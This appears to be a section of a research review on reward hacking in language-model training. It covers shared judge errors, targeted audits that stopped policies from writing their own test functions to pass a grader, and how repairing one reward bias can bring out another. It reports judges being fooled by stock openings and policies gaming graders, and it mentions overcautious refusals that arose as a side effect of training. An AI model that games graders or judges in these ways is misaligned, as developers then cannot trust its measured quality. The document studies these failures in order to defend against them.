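Real judges seem to be much closer to the second case than developers would like. *Checking the Checkers* cites a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading AI judges carried about two effective votes. A standard formula shows how much correlation that implies. If n judges have equally large errors and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging their scores reduces the noise as much as averaging

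n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. Nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44. Adding more judges hardly helps, because even an unlimited number with that correlation would be worth only 1/ρ, or about 2.3.

A majority vote among judges removes errors that only one judge makes but keeps errors that most of the judges make. A policy can easily trigger many of these shared errors. *Checking the Checkers* reports that single symbols and stock openings make Llama-3-70B accept an average of 81% of wrong answers, compared with 67% for Qwen2.5-72B, 15% for GPT-4o and 6% for OpenAI's o1. A policy that learned one of these openings would often fool both Llama and Qwen, even though they come from different companies.

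Requiring every judge to approve would work better against this trigger, because a panel that included o1 could accept no more of these answers than o1 does alone. The panel would reject more correct answers, since any judge could block one, but false rejections usually do less harm in training than exploitable false acceptances.

Reward models share errors too. In experiments described by Lamparth and colleagues, an AI judge preferred replies chosen by a group of reward models to those chosen by a single one. But the group still favoured longer summaries, because all its members had learned to favour them. Developers therefore gain more from adding a judge that makes different mistakes than from adding another good judge of the same kind. Anthropic's classifier system, for example, combines a probe with a language model.

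### Spending a few strong checks where they matter most

Developers sometimes have a reliable check that takes too many resources to run on every answer. Egashira and colleagues ran a perfect verifier on all answers at regular intervals, but needed it every second step to prevent the worst collapse. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead ask which answers to check at each step and how to reward the wrong ones that the check catches.

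Li and colleagues use GRPO, which reinforces a wrongly accepted answer most when few other answers in its group pass, so catching the error helps most in those groups. They sort the groups by number of passing answers and check whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest, until they have checked about a third of all passing answers.

The reward for a caught answer matters just as much. In one of Li and colleagues' environments, a pass earns 3.5 points and an ordinary failure earns 0.5. In a group with four false acceptances and twelve failures, the false acceptances have an advantage of +2.25 before dividing by the standard deviation. If they are caught and given 0.5, all 16 rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues instead give them 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5. This makes their advantage −2.25, so training pushes the policy away from the trick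 as strongly as it would have pushed towards it.

The test used programming problems that the policy could pass by writing its own test function, which the grader then ran. Each run started from a model that already exploited the grader in 24% of its answers.

| Which passing answers get the strong check | Share of answers exploiting the grader, last ten of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single answers at random | 46–56% |
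| Whole groups at random | 36–52% |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | Near zero |

All the checked runs used the same penalty and the same budget rule. The successful method used about half as many strong checks as random selection, because the budget was a share of passing answers and fewer answers passed once exploitation stopped. Its policy almost entirely stopped producing the trigger, with fewer than 0.4% of answers defining their own tests, compared with 84 to 95% when the groups were chosen at random. The policies that Egashira and colleagues trained with an occasional perfect verifier usually kept producing the trigger.

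In an arithmetic environment, the method needed only 28% as many checks as checking every passing answer, and its accuracy was within about two percentage points. Li and colleagues also tried two corrections designed to match a full check on average. Both nearly ended exploitation, but the policies trained with them were 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems, apparently because the corrections made individual updates noisier.

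Checking must reach a minimum rate to suppress exploitation. Checking 10% of passing answers left exploitation above 40% in both runs, while checking 20% was enough to suppress it. Developers can partly forecast whether a given rate will be enough. Li and colleagues added up the advantages that false acceptances would receive under the starting policy after the planned checks. The sign of the total correctly predicted the outcome of 33 of 39 runs.

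The method doesn't require anyone to know the trigger, so it is useful against errors that an audit has missed. But the strong check must have no exploitable errors of its own, since training would push the policy towards exploiting those next. In these experiments the strong checks were easy to run and assumed to be reliable. A developer who must rely on a tired expert for the strong check has less reason to expect the same result. The runs were also short, so exploitation might return later.

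### How removing one bias can bring out another

Lamparth and colleagues raise the main objection to repairing one bias at a time. After a developer removes one feature from the reward, training still pushes the policy toward whatever else the proxy overrates. The remaining biases are often correlated with the one removed. For example, a policy trained with a length penalty can shorten its replies by leaving out expressions of doubt. If the reward model also gives confident replies higher scores, leaving out doubt raises the reward both by shortening the reply and by making it sound more confident.

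Developers usually build and test a repair on the audit distribution, but the harm appears in the policy-induced distribution, so they can easily miss it. Lamparth and colleagues classify repairs by comparing a policy optimized against the repaired proxy with one optimized against the original.

| Change in true quality | Other tracked biases stay the same | Some other tracked bias changes |
|---|---|---|
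| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A developer can overcorrect by subtracting too much, in which case a smaller correction would help. Overcorrection can also happen because the feature carried real information about quality, and then even a partial correction may do harm. The class a repair falls into can also depend on the data used to build it, such as human judgments or an AI judge's.

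### Why no score on audit data can certify a repair

Lamparth and colleagues prove that four of these outcomes can look identical on audit data. Their proof uses a simple case with three features, which we can call length, confidence and accuracy. Each has a standard deviation of 1, and they are uncorrelated in the audit data. The reward model's score is their sum, but true quality is accuracy alone. The repair subtracts length from the score, leaving confidence plus accuracy.

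When the features are normally distributed, the exact solution for a KL penalty of strength τ raises each feature's mean by its covariance with the score, divided by τ. Removing length from the score therefore changes

mean confidence by −Cov(length, confidence)/τ

and

mean accuracy by −Cov(length, accuracy)/τ,

where the covariances come from the starting policy's replies. The table shows four possible starting policies, with τ = 1.

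| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit data, reward model, repair and true values are the same in all four rows, so any score calculated from them is also the same, including ranking accuracy, win rates and the correlation between reward and length. Knowing the true quality of every audit reply or adding more features to the audit wouldn't help tell the rows apart, because they differ only in what the starting policy writes.

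The published proof assumes that length and confidence are positively correlated, so confidence falls in its example of substitution. The definition counts a change in either direction, which seems too broad to me, since a policy that became less overconfident as a side effect would count as contaminated. The table above reverses the sign of the correlation to show the more worrying case, where confidence rises, and the proof still holds.

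The proof also requires audit data from a source other than the starting policy. A developer who audits the starting policy's own replies and knows τ can estimate both optimized policies without training either, by weighting each reply by exp(score/τ), once with the original score and once with the repaired one. But this estimate becomes unreliable when the optimized policy mostly writes replies that the starting policy rarely produced, which is when exploitation is most likely.

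Ranking benchmarks also don't measure the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged, but under a fixed KL penalty it has the same effect as doubling τ. Subtracting a feature usually changes the spread of the scores, so a repair can strengthen or weaken optimization without changing the results of a ranking benchmark.

Audit scores still have some use. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n selection and 0.61 with results under reinforcement learning. An audit can help a developer choose which repair to try, but the developer still has to optimize a policy to find out whether the repair worked.

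### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether substitution happens in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a leading 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward and ran each setting with four random seeds. They then gave the policies multiple-choice exam questions and open trivia questions, and asked them how likely their trivia answers were to be right.

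| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reply length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The penalty shortened replies as intended, but with the larger penalty the policy also got many more trivia questions wrong while becoming slightly more confident. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed both problems. Neither appeared after training without a penalty, and the changes with the 4-point penalty were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

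The experiment clearly shows that a length penalty can do hidden damage, but it is less clear that the damage came from pressure moving from length to confidence. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the growing gap between them came from lost accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change. The penalty might have been excessive and lowered accuracy in some other way. It was a fixed amount, not an estimate of the reward model's actual bias, and there was little length exploitation to repair, since training without a penalty had lengthened replies by only 12 tokens. They also found no significant change in agreement with a user who challenges a correct answer.

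In a separate experiment that they cite, researchers trained three other models with a length penalty and found a different side effect. Quality still declined late in training, and the researchers traced the decline to overcautious refusals. They showed this through examples and didn't measure how much more common refusals had become.

### What published repairs have reported

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on repairing biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough to certify a successful repair. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these, including the work by Fein and colleagues, came from the retest described earlier. Twelve measured an improvement in the policy's quality but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the repair's effect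 on the policy's quality.

Many of the repairs may have worked, because the finding is only that measurements are missing. Some of the twelve tracked one or two features. One reported reply length and found that refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. None measured the policy's confidence, which is an obvious thing to check after shortening its replies.

### A procedure for checking a repair

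Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can place the repair in the right class by measuring true quality and every relevant bias on the outputs of both optimized policies. This follows almost directly from how they define the classes, but developers can use it to decide what to measure. Combined with their practical recommendations, it gives the following procedure.

1. List the features to track before testing the repair. Include length, confidence, agreement with the user, formatting and refusals, along with any other bias that an audit has found in this proxy.
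2. Choose a measure of true quality that doesn't share the proxy's instructions or training data. Use several kinds of task, since multiple-choice questions alone would have missed the damage in the length experiment.
3. Record the standard deviation of the proxy's scores before and after the repair. If it has changed, rescale the repaired scores so that both policies face similar pressure.
4. Starting from the same model, optimize one policy against the original proxy and another against the repaired one. Use the same settings and several random seeds.
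5. Have both policies answer the same new prompts. Measure true quality and every feature on the list, and calculate the differences with confidence intervals.
6. Use the table of outcomes to classify the repair. Treat a difference as zero only if its confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude a change that would matter.
7. If quality fell, try subtracting a quarter, a half and three quarters of the original correction. If one of these improves quality, the full correction was too large.
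8. Repeat the comparison with a starting model from another family. If the repair was fitted to data, also refit it to data from a different source.

### What the procedure costs and misses

Testing two proxies with four seeds and two starting models requires 16 training runs, before any tests of partial corrections. Best-of-n selection takes much less compute but applies less optimization pressure. Trusted labels are a further expense. With 1,000 separate questions for each policy and accuracy near 50%, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy between two policies is about 4 percentage points. Variation between training runs can add more uncertainty than that. In the length experiment, the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at the larger penalty ran from 29% to 52%, even with four runs.

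Tracking more features makes the check more thorough but also produces more false alarms. Lamparth and colleagues accept this because they would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a substitution. A developer tracking many features could instead use fresh outputs to retest any feature that changed.

The procedure compares averages, so it can miss a change that makes some replies much longer and others much shorter. Someone also has to decide which features count as biases. Length is partly a sign of useful detail, and if a developer classes it as a legitimate part of quality, a shift towards longer replies won't count as substitution.

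The procedure's main limitation is that a developer can only track features that someone has thought of. It can show that no listed bias replaced the old one, but a policy that passes every check could still have picked up an unlisted habit, such as mentioning goblins. Word counts would probably catch that habit, but not a policy that had learned to invent more convincing evidence, because its wording could stay much the same. A hurried judge might record that change as an improvement in quality.
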